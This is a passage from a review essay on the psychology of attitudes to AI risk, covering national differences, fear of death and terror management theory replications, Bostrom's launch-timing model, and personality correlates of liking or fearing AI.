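A country can also rank high on one measure and low on another. Indians were among the most afraid in Dong's survey but had one of the weakest preferences for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's. Someone can fear an AI doctor and still want their country to develop AI quickly.

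Researchers who study Europe often use uncertainty avoidance, a measure of how uncomfortable people in a country are with ambiguous situations. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede derived it from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. People in Denmark and Sweden, which score low, have generally been more positive about robots and AI than people in Greece, which has one of the highest scores. But Danes and Swedes are also richer, trust their governments more and use more digital technology. The European Union has fewer than 30 countries, and they differ in so many ways that researchers can't easily tell which difference explains the attitudes.

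Dong's results also count against a simple version of this explanation. Japan (92) and Türkiye (85) score high on uncertainty avoidance but have little fear of AI, while the United States (46) and India (40) score much lower and have more fear. China, with a low score and little fear, fits the explanation.

### Culture, trust, exposure and money

Some national differences that look cultural may come from people's circumstances, such as how much they trust their government. Trust could reduce support for AI regulation if people worry less about AI because they expect officials to deal with it, but it could also make them more willing to let those officials regulate it. These effects could cancel out, which might be why Lundgren and Tallberg found no overall relation between trust and support for regulation.

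The effect of exposure to AI is just as unclear. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57% of those in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies also used AI more at work, which might suggest that using AI increases trust in it. In YouGov's 2023 American poll, however, the most frequent users were the most concerned about extinction.

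Economic prospects have somewhat better support as an explanation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put less weight on safety because they expect AI to bring growth. Within the countries they studied, people with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs, who may expect to gain more from AI, also put less weight on safety than others did. National culture can't explain a difference within a country, but differences in knowledge or in how secure people's lives are might.

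Migrants would provide a better test of culture. If people from India and Denmark who live in the same German city and have similar jobs still differed in their fear of AI, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the local government or economy.

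## Fear of death and fear of extinction, from the 1980s experiments to writing on AI

Cultural theorists think people fear whatever threatens their way of life. The anthropologist Ernest Becker thought that ways of life exist largely to protect people from the fear of death. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), he argued that humans are animals who know they will die, and that nobody could bear to keep this in mind all day. Religions help by promising an afterlife. Secular cultures instead let people feel part of something that will outlast them, through raising children, serving a country or writing a book.

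Writers on AI have compared extinction with personal death to make three claims. The first is that people deny AI risk as they deny death. The second is that people can live well with the risk, as they do with death. The third is that because everyone now alive will die anyway, it is worth accepting more risk to build an AI that might cure ageing.

### Psychic numbing

In 1962 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima. Many told him they had known people were dying around them but had soon stopped feeling anything about it. Lifton called this psychic numbing. He later argued that people who had never been near an explosion showed a milder form of it, because they knew a nuclear war could kill them but carried on as if it couldn't.

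A numbed person, unlike someone in denial, accepts the facts. They might give a high p(doom) and feel nothing, and a survey without questions about feelings would not detect their numbness.

Lifton also used the term "symbolic immortality" for the sense of living on through one's children, work or country. He thought nuclear weapons weakened this sense, because people can't live on through descendants or readers if a nuclear war leaves none.

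His evidence came from interviews, so it can't show how common numbing is. Numbing is also hard to distinguish from a sensible decision not to dwell on a danger. An office worker who thought about nuclear war once a month in 1983 may have been numb, or may have decided that thinking about it daily would not help prevent it.

### Reminding people of death in the laboratory

In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's ideas into terror management theory. Its central claim, as Heidenreich, Noyon and colleagues (2021), in *Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, summarise it, is that awareness of death could cause crippling fear if people had no mental defences against it. A person's worldview is one of these defences. If so, reminding people of death should make them defend their worldview more strongly, and a typical experiment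 tests this in three steps:

1. Researchers randomly assign people to write about their own death or about something else. The death group describes the emotions that the thought arouses and what will happen to them as they die. The comparison group answers the same questions about something like dental pain, which is unpleasant but doesn't kill. Psychologists call the death reminder mortality salience.
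2. Everyone spends a few minutes on an unrelated task. According to the theory, people at first push thoughts of death away, but after two to six minutes they can't keep this up, and they start to defend their worldview instead.
3. The researchers measure that defence. In a common version, Americans read an essay criticising the United States, supposedly by an immigrant, and rate its author. A lower rating counts as a stronger defence.

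Early experiments suggested that thinking about death could strongly affect people's judgments. In 1989 Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked a small group of municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first written about their own death set an average of $455, while the others set an average of $50. Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher (2010) combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and people's responses, or about 12% of the variance, which is a large effect for a few minutes of writing. If the effect extended to AI, a funeral or a health scare could noticeably change what someone thinks of it.

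### The failures to replicate

Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a classic version of the experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. To test whether replications work better when the original researchers help design them, they had some laboratories follow a protocol developed with advice from experts on the theory, while others designed their own. They could not answer the question because the effect did not appear under any condition. The version published in 2022 reported an average difference between the groups of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), so the data fit anything from no effect to a small one.

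Supporters of the theory objected that the team had not followed its own plan for which data to include. Another group then reanalysed the results under many rules for including laboratories and participants. Most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect, as Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports.

Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, ran five studies meant to extend the theory but did not find its basic effect. In one study, people who had written about death set an average bail of $383, against $328 in the comparison groups. In the next, the difference went the other way, with $244 after writing about death and $321 after writing about dental pain. Chance could easily have produced either gap. When Treger and colleagues pooled 651 ratings of the anti-American essay from all five studies, the average correlation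 was close to zero. Most of their participants took part online, which may have mattered, but the fifth study took place largely in person and did not find the effect either. Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and 784 Americans online, and could not reproduce the effect on patriotism in either group.

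In the first of the five studies, Treger and colleagues asked 47 people to write about all human life suddenly ending, a topic especially relevant to AI. They expected this to work like a reminder of personal death. These people answered much like those who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. With groups of 41 to 60 people, though, the study would have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time.

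### What survives of terror management theory

The death reminder does at least make people think about death. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this in 22 laboratories in 11 countries with about 3,400 people. After the writing task, some participants filled in missing letters in words such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words. But the effect was stronger without a delay, the opposite of what most supporters of the theory expect.

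There is much weaker evidence that these thoughts then change people's opinions about something else. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 600 studies using several statistical methods meant to correct for failed studies that were never published. The methods often gave conflicting results. Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the studies probably detected something real, but that most were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) interprets the same review more harshly, as possibly the end of the theory.

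Chen and colleagues advise anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variance. A study needs roughly 240 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation that small. According to Rife and colleagues, some experiments in this field used as few as 17 people.

None of these replications measured views of AI. Karl MacDorman (2005) came closer when he found that people shown a picture of an unsettling humanoid robot responded somewhat like people reminded of death. But his study was small, used a kind of measure that later proved problematic, and wasn't about AI risk. A direct test would be to remind a random half of a large sample of their own deaths, then ask everyone for their p(doom).

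The theory's prediction isn't obvious. Someone whose worldview includes faith in technology might defend it by dismissing the danger, while someone who expects to live on through their grandchildren might become more alarmed. Researchers would first have to measure these beliefs and predict who would become more alarmed and who less.

### Do people deny AI risk as they deny death?

The Buddhist chaplain Alex Sarkissian sees denial of death mainly among AI's most enthusiastic supporters. His *What AI Has To Do With Death* notes that many investors in research to end ageing are also leaders in AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has put hundreds of millions of dollars into biotechnology companies in the field. Sarkissian thinks some of the urgency about AI comes from a wish to escape human vulnerability. By contrast, researchers who test messages about AI have suggested that the public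 avoids the subject of extinction because it reminds people of death.

Some people may react in a similar way. In the comments on a 2025 essay about AI doom, one reader described trying to discuss the subject with two married friends. The husband was interested, but the wife found it too stressful and refused to continue. Her avoidance doesn't mean she thought the danger was unreal.

Almost nobody who avoids thinking about death believes they will live forever, whereas people who reject AI risk usually give reasons, such as doubts that AI systems will have dangerous aims or that researchers will build such systems soon. This difference weakens the comparison between the two fears. The reasons may be wrong, but calling them denial doesn't show why. A simpler explanation for most people's calm is that they think extinction by AI is unlikely.

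Lifton's idea of numbing fits some of the polling better. Jain's report includes voters who thought extinction by AI was likely but didn't name AI as one of their top two issues. Some of them may believe in the danger without feeling it.

A sceptic could also accuse people who are alarmed about AI of denial, saying that they have moved their fear of cancer or old age onto a more dramatic threat. Sarkissian doubts that unconscious fear of death explains most worry about AI, because people can see for themselves that the world is fragile. By the same reasoning, a cheerful view of AI could rest on visible facts, such as its uses in medicine. To show that fear of death causes either view, researchers would need evidence that changing the fear changes the view, and they have struggled to produce it in experiments.

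### Dignity, grief and acceptance

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a post announcing a new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity would not learn to control advanced AI in time, and that people should therefore try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. His pessimism was sincere, though the date left some readers unsure whether he was joking.

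Yudkowsky defined dignity by humanity's odds of survival, the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. He did not mean that people should prepare to die. Anything that doubles the odds earns one "bit" of dignity. If the chance of survival is 1%, doubling the odds from 1:99 to 2:99 raises it to about 2%. If the chance is 50%, doubling the odds raises it to 67%.

On this scale, safety research counts as progress even when it will probably fail, so a person who has lost hope still has something to work for. Yudkowsky also thought the scale would discourage people from desperate schemes that depend on several lucky breaks at once. But some of the comfort comes from the choice of scale. One bit of dignity saves about 80 million lives in expectation when the chance of survival is 1%, and more than a billion when it is 50%.

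Ruby Bloom helps run LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky posted his announcement, and wrote a longer account of living with such beliefs in "A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom" (2025). Bloom compares the situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness who has only a few years left, though no one knows how many, except that the illness affects everyone. Bloom had expected technology to let people live for thousands of years, and had recently become a parent.

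Much of Bloom's advice would suit someone who is seriously ill: sleep, see friends, enjoy good food, and make room for grief instead of fighting it. Bloom borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to tolerate painful feelings while they pursue what they value. Bloom says people should accept that they feel awful but keep trying to change the situation causing it.

Bloom also recognises that feelings can distort the estimate. Depression makes every prediction gloomier. A person may also be tempted to raise their p(doom) because certainty is easier to bear than uncertainty, and because bad news hurts less when it is expected. The appeal of certainty could also lead someone to feel sure that nothing will happen.

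The comments show how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of fear. One reader first felt doomed when an illness coincided with a run of AI news, and then had panic attacks for months. The illness may have made the news feel more real, though it wasn't evidence about AI. Another reader thought continually re-examining one's doom resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, and suggested spending a few minutes imagining p(doom) was close to zero. Others objected that nobody could justify an estimate above 80% for an unprecedented event.

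Sarkissian also writes about smaller losses. When an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Dave White called it "a kind of dying", because so much of his identity rested on being good at mathematics. Grief fits this case better than it fits extinction, because the loss has already happened, at least in part.

### When acceptance becomes resignation

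People live well with the knowledge of death, so perhaps they can live well with AI risk too, but an AI catastrophe, unlike death, is not certain. A 90-year-old who accepts that she will die loses nothing, because nothing she does could make her immortal. If millions of people accept that AI will kill everyone, fewer of them will vote, protest or do research to stop it, which makes the catastrophe more likely.

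Bloom's distinction between feelings and facts deals with this in principle, but in practice it may be hard to grieve for the world and work to save it day after day. One of Bloom's readers put the default chance of doom above 99% and thought that the few policies that might prevent it were far out of reach for any real government. For someone who believes that, there is little difference between acceptance and resignation.

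The survey by Billet and his colleagues suggests that expecting the world to end soon does not make people passive, but people can expect a catastrophe without having accepted it.

Sarkissian thinks alarm is a sane response to AI and has seen it lead people to change their lives to help, but warns that it can turn into panic or paralysis. If so, some acceptance might keep alarmed people active for longer. Researchers could test this by tracking people who worry about AI over several years to see whether those who coped better did more or less about the risk.

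### What extinction would take away

Extinction also differs from an ordinary death because it removes much of what consoles people about dying. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explored this in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), using "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death.

Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects most people would be deeply distressed and would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher whose work might take 50 years would have little reason to continue, and so would many people who write books or reform institutions.

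Part of this distress might be for children and friends who would die in the collision. Scheffler therefore adds a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and will die out, though nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks people would find this almost as bleak. If he is right, their distress in this case must come from the absence of future people, whom they would never have met.

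He concludes from this that, in one respect, the survival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to people than their own survival. People know that they and everyone they love will die, and they still find their lives worthwhile, but they might not if they knew that humanity would end soon afterwards.

Two philosophers replied in the same book. Harry Frankfurt argued that music, friendship and the relief of pain would keep their value even if humanity had no future. Susan Wolf pointed out that humanity will end eventually anyway, which raises the question of why people don't already despair. She also thought that people in an infertile world might recover a sense of purpose by caring for one another.

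Scheffler's claim about how people would react is a conjecture, and surveys give it only mixed support. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. Most people don't seem to think first of the lost future when they compare numbers of deaths, although they might still miss that future if they had to live without it.

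Scheffler's argument explains why advice for the dying may not transfer to people like Bloom, who regrets that nothing they care about will carry on after they die. But Scheffler's characters know the end is coming. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% still sees a 90% chance that AI won't prevent their work and their grandchildren from outlasting them, and can reasonably go on planning for both.

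### If everyone dies anyway, how much AI risk is acceptable?

Nick Bostrom helped make existential risk an academic subject. His earlier work gave great weight to future generations, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

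In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is so low that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance that it goes badly, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on how many years success would add to people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

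These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, but a person can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a life expectancy of 40 years, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives a wait of a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. Waiting another year would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would miss the long life they would otherwise have had, so there is no further benefit to waiting.

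If the starting risk were 20%, the best wait would be eight months. Bostrom adds many refinements, such as valuing distant years less, which usually change the length of the wait but not the general picture. He suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then perhaps pausing briefly, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have the actual system. He also says the models don't justify any policy on their own.

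The best date differs between people. Someone old or seriously ill has less to lose and less time to wait, so on this reasoning they should accept a higher risk than a healthy 25-year-old. Binder (2021) had reached a related conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, where a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

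### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Critics object most often to what the calculation leaves out. The Swedish mathematician Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation ignores future generations and most of what living people want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom never mentions.

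Scheffler's argument strengthens this objection. Many people alive today want humanity to continue, so a view that counts only them need not count only their years of life. In the LessWrong discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he was working out what follows from one part of ethics and does not endorse the narrower view as a whole. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise opposes giving extinction far more moral weight than ordinary risks.

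One commenter proposed a version of the model with a modest concern for the future, in which people will give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example above, this lengthens the wait from nine years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Another commenter noticed that Bostrom's formula makes no distinction between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Few would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, so life expectancy can't be all that matters, even if only people alive today count. Others pointed out that Bostrom's simple model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as the possibility that a small group might use superintelligence to control everyone else permanently.

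Several people also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom replied that better medicine against ageing would justify waiting longer for superintelligence, but that progress on such medicine has been slow. The objection may be the most practical one, because it suggests a way for people who fear death to live longer at much less risk to everyone else.

Bostrom establishes that delay has a downside, which advocates of a pause should weigh. His threshold of 97% is much less well supported, because it depends on a very large gain in lifespan, on leaving out most of what people value besides more years, and on treating "never" as the only alternative to "now".

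### Alarm and hope from the same fear

Fear of death can lead people to opposite views of AI. Someone who dreads dying may want to stop AI because it could kill them in ten years, or speed it up because it might save them from dying in 30. Sarkissian describes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that slowing AI is a kind of murder, because advanced AI could prevent so many deaths. Bloom has felt both hope and alarm, and the hope of living for thousands of years made the prospect of doom more painful.

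This would make the effect of fear of death easy to miss in a survey. If the fear made half the population more worried about AI and the other half more hopeful, the correlation between fear of death and worry about AI would be close to zero, even though the fear influenced everyone. To detect the effect, researchers would have to ask people whether they expect AI to lengthen their lives and analyze the two groups separately. The hopeful group could be large, judging by the excitement about longer lives in the British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal.

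## Personality and attitudes to AI since the late 2010s

Some people worry more than others about almost everything, from their health to drunk drivers, and may worry about AI for the same reason. Since the late 2010s, psychologists have tested this by giving people a personality questionnaire and one about AI. They have found mostly small links between the two. But most AI questionnaires measure how much people like AI, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is.

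### The Big Five

Most of these studies use the Big Five, which describe personality by five broad traits:

- Openness: curiosity, imagination and interest in new things
- Conscientiousness: being organised, careful and hard-working
- Extraversion: being outgoing, talkative and energetic
- Agreeableness: being kind, cooperative and inclined to trust others
- Neuroticism: being prone to anxiety

People rate how well short descriptions such as "can be tense" fit them. Researchers average each person's ratings for each trait, so everyone gets a score on all five.

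Researchers have made conflicting predictions about some of these traits. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, expected conscientious people to dislike AI because its workings are hard to understand, while Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, expected them to like it because it can make work more productive. Schepman and Rodway also proposed two opposite hypotheses for extraversion. Both teams expected open and agreeable people to be more positive about AI, and neurotic people to be more negative.

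### How psychologists build an attitude scale

Stein and colleagues also developed an AI questionnaire, the ATTARI-12. They wrote 24 statements about AI in general, half favourable and half unfavourable. Some were about what people think ("AI will make this world a better place"), some about what they feel ("I am afraid of AI") and some about what they want to do, such as using or avoiding AI. They then dropped statements that were ambiguous, too specific or too similar, leaving 12.

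They then tested the scale on 490 Americans, who answered the 12 statements very consistently (Cronbach's alpha of 0.93). People's scores correlated with their attitudes to robots (0.68) and voice assistants (0.60), but hardly at all with their tendency to give answers that make them look good (0.04). When 150 German students answered twice, about a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.80. This correlation would have been lower if passing moods had much influence on the answers.

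The GAAIS gives separate scores for favourable and unfavourable attitudes to AI. In *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2020), Schepman and Rodway found through factor analysis that the two kinds of statement formed distinct groups. The favourable statements are mostly about usefulness and excitement, and the unfavourable ones about errors, spying, unethical organisations and loss of control. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* (2026), a study of trainee teachers, supports keeping two scores because a person can find AI useful and still fear it.

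Stein and colleagues counter that liking and fearing AI are two ends of one spectrum, but their own data only partly support this. A single overall attitude accounted for 79% of what people's answers had in common, and the other 21% came from a tendency to answer the negatively worded statements alike. That tendency could reflect real ambivalence, or only a habit of responding to negative sentences in a certain way.

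Other scales measure anxiety. In *Born to Fear the Machine?*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) describe the four parts of the AI Anxiety Scale, covering learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, humanlike robots, and AI that malfunctions or escapes human oversight. Only the last has much to do with catastrophe. Someone who dreads learning new software and finds humanoid robots creepy could score high overall without believing that AI threatens humanity.

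### Disliking AI and thinking it dangerous

Many scales mainly measure discomfort. *When self-control is no longer a protective factor* (2026) used 11 statements adapted from a scale about robots, including one about feeling very nervous in front of a robot or AI. A retired teacher who finds chatbots confusing might strongly agree with that statement, while a safety researcher who uses AI all day might disagree and still have a p(doom) of 30%. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026) showed that Schepman and Rodway's shortened, ten-item GAAIS predicts how comfortable people are with seven types of AI application. This makes it useful for predicting who will accept AI products, but not necessarily who expects a disaster.

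Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, measured general attitudes to AI and fear of the singularity in 159 Americans. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. Participants rated AI in general as good or bad, then responded to seven statements about fear of the singularity, including one about AI becoming uncontrollable. On average, they were mildly positive about AI (4.79 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral) but leaned towards agreeing with the fearful statements (3.38 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral). Liking AI and fearing the singularity correlated at −0.30, so they shared only about 9% of their variance.

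The difference between disliking AI and fearing that it will end humanity is even clearer when people are compared by age. Stein and colleagues found that older people liked AI less, but in YouGov's 2023 poll, young people were more concerned about AI ending humanity. A researcher who used dislike of AI to measure fear of extinction would have got the effect of age backwards.

### Catastrophic views in June 2023

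Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked about catastrophe more directly for *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025). In June 2023, they surveyed 402 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). They also answered questionnaires on personality, loneliness, self-esteem, social skills and interest in technology.

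Opinion was divided, but a majority disagreed with the catastrophic statements. People had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact if they were more agreeable, less neurotic, less lonely, more socially confident or more familiar with technology. Some of these findings may overlap, because neuroticism, loneliness and low self-esteem often occur in the same people. The link with technology is also partly circular, since people who enjoy trying new technology will tend to like AI.

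Despite the paper's title, the statements measure worry, not p(doom). Hedrih's March 2026 headline is also out of date, because it describes answers from nearly three years earlier. But it is consistent with YouGov's 2023 poll, in which slightly fewer than half of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity.

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned half of their participants to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey, to test whether this changed their views. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, a similar experiment by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues with 220 people in April 2023, found that a first conversation did not change how people felt about AI in general. A little experience therefore probably doesn't explain why people familiar with technology are more favourable. Experience doesn't always reassure people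 either. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, learning about platforms where AI agents talk to one another without human involvement made people see AI as more of an existential threat, and the effect was largest among heavy AI users.

### The coefficients side by side

Two Asian studies allow a comparison with the American results. *GAAIS-J* (2025) tested a Japanese version of the GAAIS, with questions about generative AI. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* (2026) surveyed 253 students in China. The table gives the correlation of each trait with attitudes to AI:

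| Trait | Stein and colleagues, overall liking | *GAAIS-J*, positive attitudes | *GAAIS-J*, negative attitudes | Chinese medical students, positive attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08* | 0.30 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.04* | 0.09 | −0.02* | −0.03* |
| Neuroticism | −0.07* | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.04* |

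\* Could easily be chance.

The most consistent finding is that agreeable people liked AI more, with agreeableness explaining about 4% to 5% of the variance in attitudes in each study. Guingrich and Graziano found a link in the same direction, and Schepman and Rodway found that agreeable people were more forgiving of AI's drawbacks. People high in openness also liked AI more in all three countries, though the strength of the link varied.

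The results for conscientiousness contradict each other, and the gap between Japan and China is far too large to be due to chance. Conscientious medical students may think more about errors that could harm patients. Extraversion hardly matters in any of the three samples, although Schepman and Rodway found that introverts were more positive about AI.

Neuroticism seems to have only a small effect on attitudes to AI. Stein and colleagues found no significant link, but their result is compatible with the Japanese correlation of −0.17. Their sample of 298 people gave a correlation of −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.04. Even if −0.17 is right, neuroticism explains only about 3% of the variance in liking AI.

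Neuroticism may be more closely related to particular worries. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* (2026), another study of Chinese students, more neurotic students were slightly more concerned about data privacy and security. Among the medical students in the table, neuroticism had a correlation of −0.26 with scores on the negative half of the questionnaire. In the usual GAAIS scoring, a higher score on that half means fewer negative attitudes toward AI. If the study followed that rule, more neurotic students tended to have more negative attitudes, as in Japan; otherwise, they tended to have fewer.

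### Trust, suspicion and conspiracy belief

Agreeable people may like AI because they tend to trust others, including the people who build it. Schepman and Rodway measured trust separately and found that people who generally trusted others saw more benefits in AI, while people who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes to it overall.

Stein and colleagues measured a related trait, conspiracy mentality, which is a general tendency to suspect that powerful people secretly control events. People who scored higher on it tended to like AI less (a correlation of −0.22). The association was just as strong after they adjusted for age, gender and the other personality traits.

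These results don't show that opponents of AI are conspiracy theorists. One of the questionnaire's five statements is that many very important things happen that the public is never told about. A well-informed person could agree with it, because AI companies test powerful models in private before releasing them. A high score can reflect poor judgement or justified distrust, and the correlation doesn't show which of the two is associated with disliking AI. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) found that people who saw AI as more autonomous were more likely to hold conspiracy beliefs about it. But many AI safety researchers worry about autonomous systems without believing in any conspiracy.

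Tan and colleagues studied 162 pairs of Chinese twins to find out whether suspicion of AI is partly inherited. They compared identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their attitudes, genes probably contribute. A simple estimate of the share of variance explained by genes is twice the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins correlated at 0.40 and fraternal twins at 0.25 (invented figures), that share would be 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30%.

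The researchers found that negative attitudes to AI were significantly heritable. Some of the same genetic influences also affected personal fear of robots and "victim sensitivity", a readiness to expect unfair treatment from others. But 162 pairs is a small sample for this method, and the margin of error in the invented example would be more than 50 percentage points either way. Heritable attitudes can also change. People don't inherit opinions about AI as such, but they may inherit a wariness of strangers that affects how they respond to a new technology.

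### Pessimism aversion and the sense of control

Temperament could also make people too calm. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in *The Coming Wave* (2023) about "pessimism aversion", a reluctance to face frightening possibilities. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) turned the idea into a scale that measures the tendency to be overly optimistic about AI's benefits and neglect its dangers. The study's 543 participants came from several countries.

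People who feel in charge of their own lives (an internal locus of control) had more positive attitudes to AI. Pessimism aversion accounted for part of this link. One interpretation is that people who are used to being in control find it hard to imagine a technology taking it away. Surprisingly, pessimism aversion had little or no relation to how much people dislike risk in general.

The scale overlaps strongly with single questions about whether people feel positive or negative about AI, so it may measure little more than liking AI. Calling someone "overly" optimistic also requires knowing how much optimism the facts justify. A questionnaire can't distinguish a person who ignores the dangers from one who has studied them and found them unconvincing.

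Feeling in control may not make everyone less afraid of AI. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (2026), a study of young Arab adults, found no direct link between locus of control and fear of AI and robots. But participants with a more internal locus of control were more anxious about future uncertainty, and those with more of this anxiety were also more afraid. People who believe they can influence what happens may feel they have to keep up with every development in AI, and become more worried as they do.

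Most researchers in this field try to explain negative attitudes, often because they want people to accept AI. Stein and colleagues, for instance, discuss how developers could make the technology "appear innocuous", although they add that objections to AI may be justified. *The mediating role of positive orientation* (2026) points out that uncritical enthusiasm also causes problems, since people who rely too much on algorithms accept wrong answers from them.

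If neurotic people like AI less than calm people do, that correlation alone doesn't show which group, if either, is misjudging it. An agreeable person may trust AI companies too much, and a suspicious person too little. Researchers could look for both errors by asking people to estimate things with known answers, such as how often a particular AI system makes mistakes. If temperament distorts judgement, anxious people should guess too high, calm people too low, or both.

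### How much personality explains

The eleven predictors that Stein and colleagues used, including age and gender, explained 14% of the variance in attitudes to AI. Eleven meaningless predictors would explain nearly 4% by chance in a sample of that size, and correcting for this lowers the 14% to about 10% or 11%. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, found that age, gender, education, income, politics, religiosity and several similar variables together explained 8% of the variance in concern about AI. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a noticeable difference.

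Poor measurement may hide part of personality's effect. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* used a fear-of-AI scale with three questions and a reliability of 0.66. Suppose that neuroticism and fear of AI really correlate at 0.20, and that the neuroticism questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90. The correlation researchers should expect to find is:

0.20 × √(0.90 × 0.66) ≈ 0.15

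The personality questionnaire Guingrich and Graziano used has the same problem, because it has only two questions per trait. On the other hand, relying on self-reports for both personality and attitudes can inflate correlations. A person who tends to give gloomy answers will look both more neurotic and more negative about AI.

People's stated attitudes to AI may also poorly predict how they treat it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments in which over 40% of participants behaved as if an AI could predict their choice, and so gave up a guaranteed dollar. Their stated feelings about AI were not associated with whether they did this.

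The samples are another limitation. Stein and colleagues recruited paid online workers, about two thirds of them men. Coelho and colleagues chose participants partly by whether they could program, and 56% leaned left politically. People who answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with technology than average, so these studies may include few of the people most uneasy about AI.

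### Separating personality from everything else

Personality overlaps with age, sex, income and AI use, and researchers can't always separate their effects. In Stein and colleagues' sample, older people liked AI less, even though they were more agreeable and agreeable people liked AI more, so adjusting for personality made the effect of age stronger. Neuroticism and agreeableness were also strongly negatively correlated (−0.53), and the slight negative relation between neuroticism and liking AI disappeared when the analysis included both traits. In other studies, an apparent effect of anxiety may therefore partly reflect distrust or hostility.

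Coelho and colleagues had a similar problem. In their statistical model, which included both fear of the singularity and general feelings about it, fear was associated with *more* positive attitudes to AI, although fear on its own correlated negatively with them. Fear and general feelings overlapped so much that this result depended on unusual people, such as those who felt good about the singularity but were also afraid of it.

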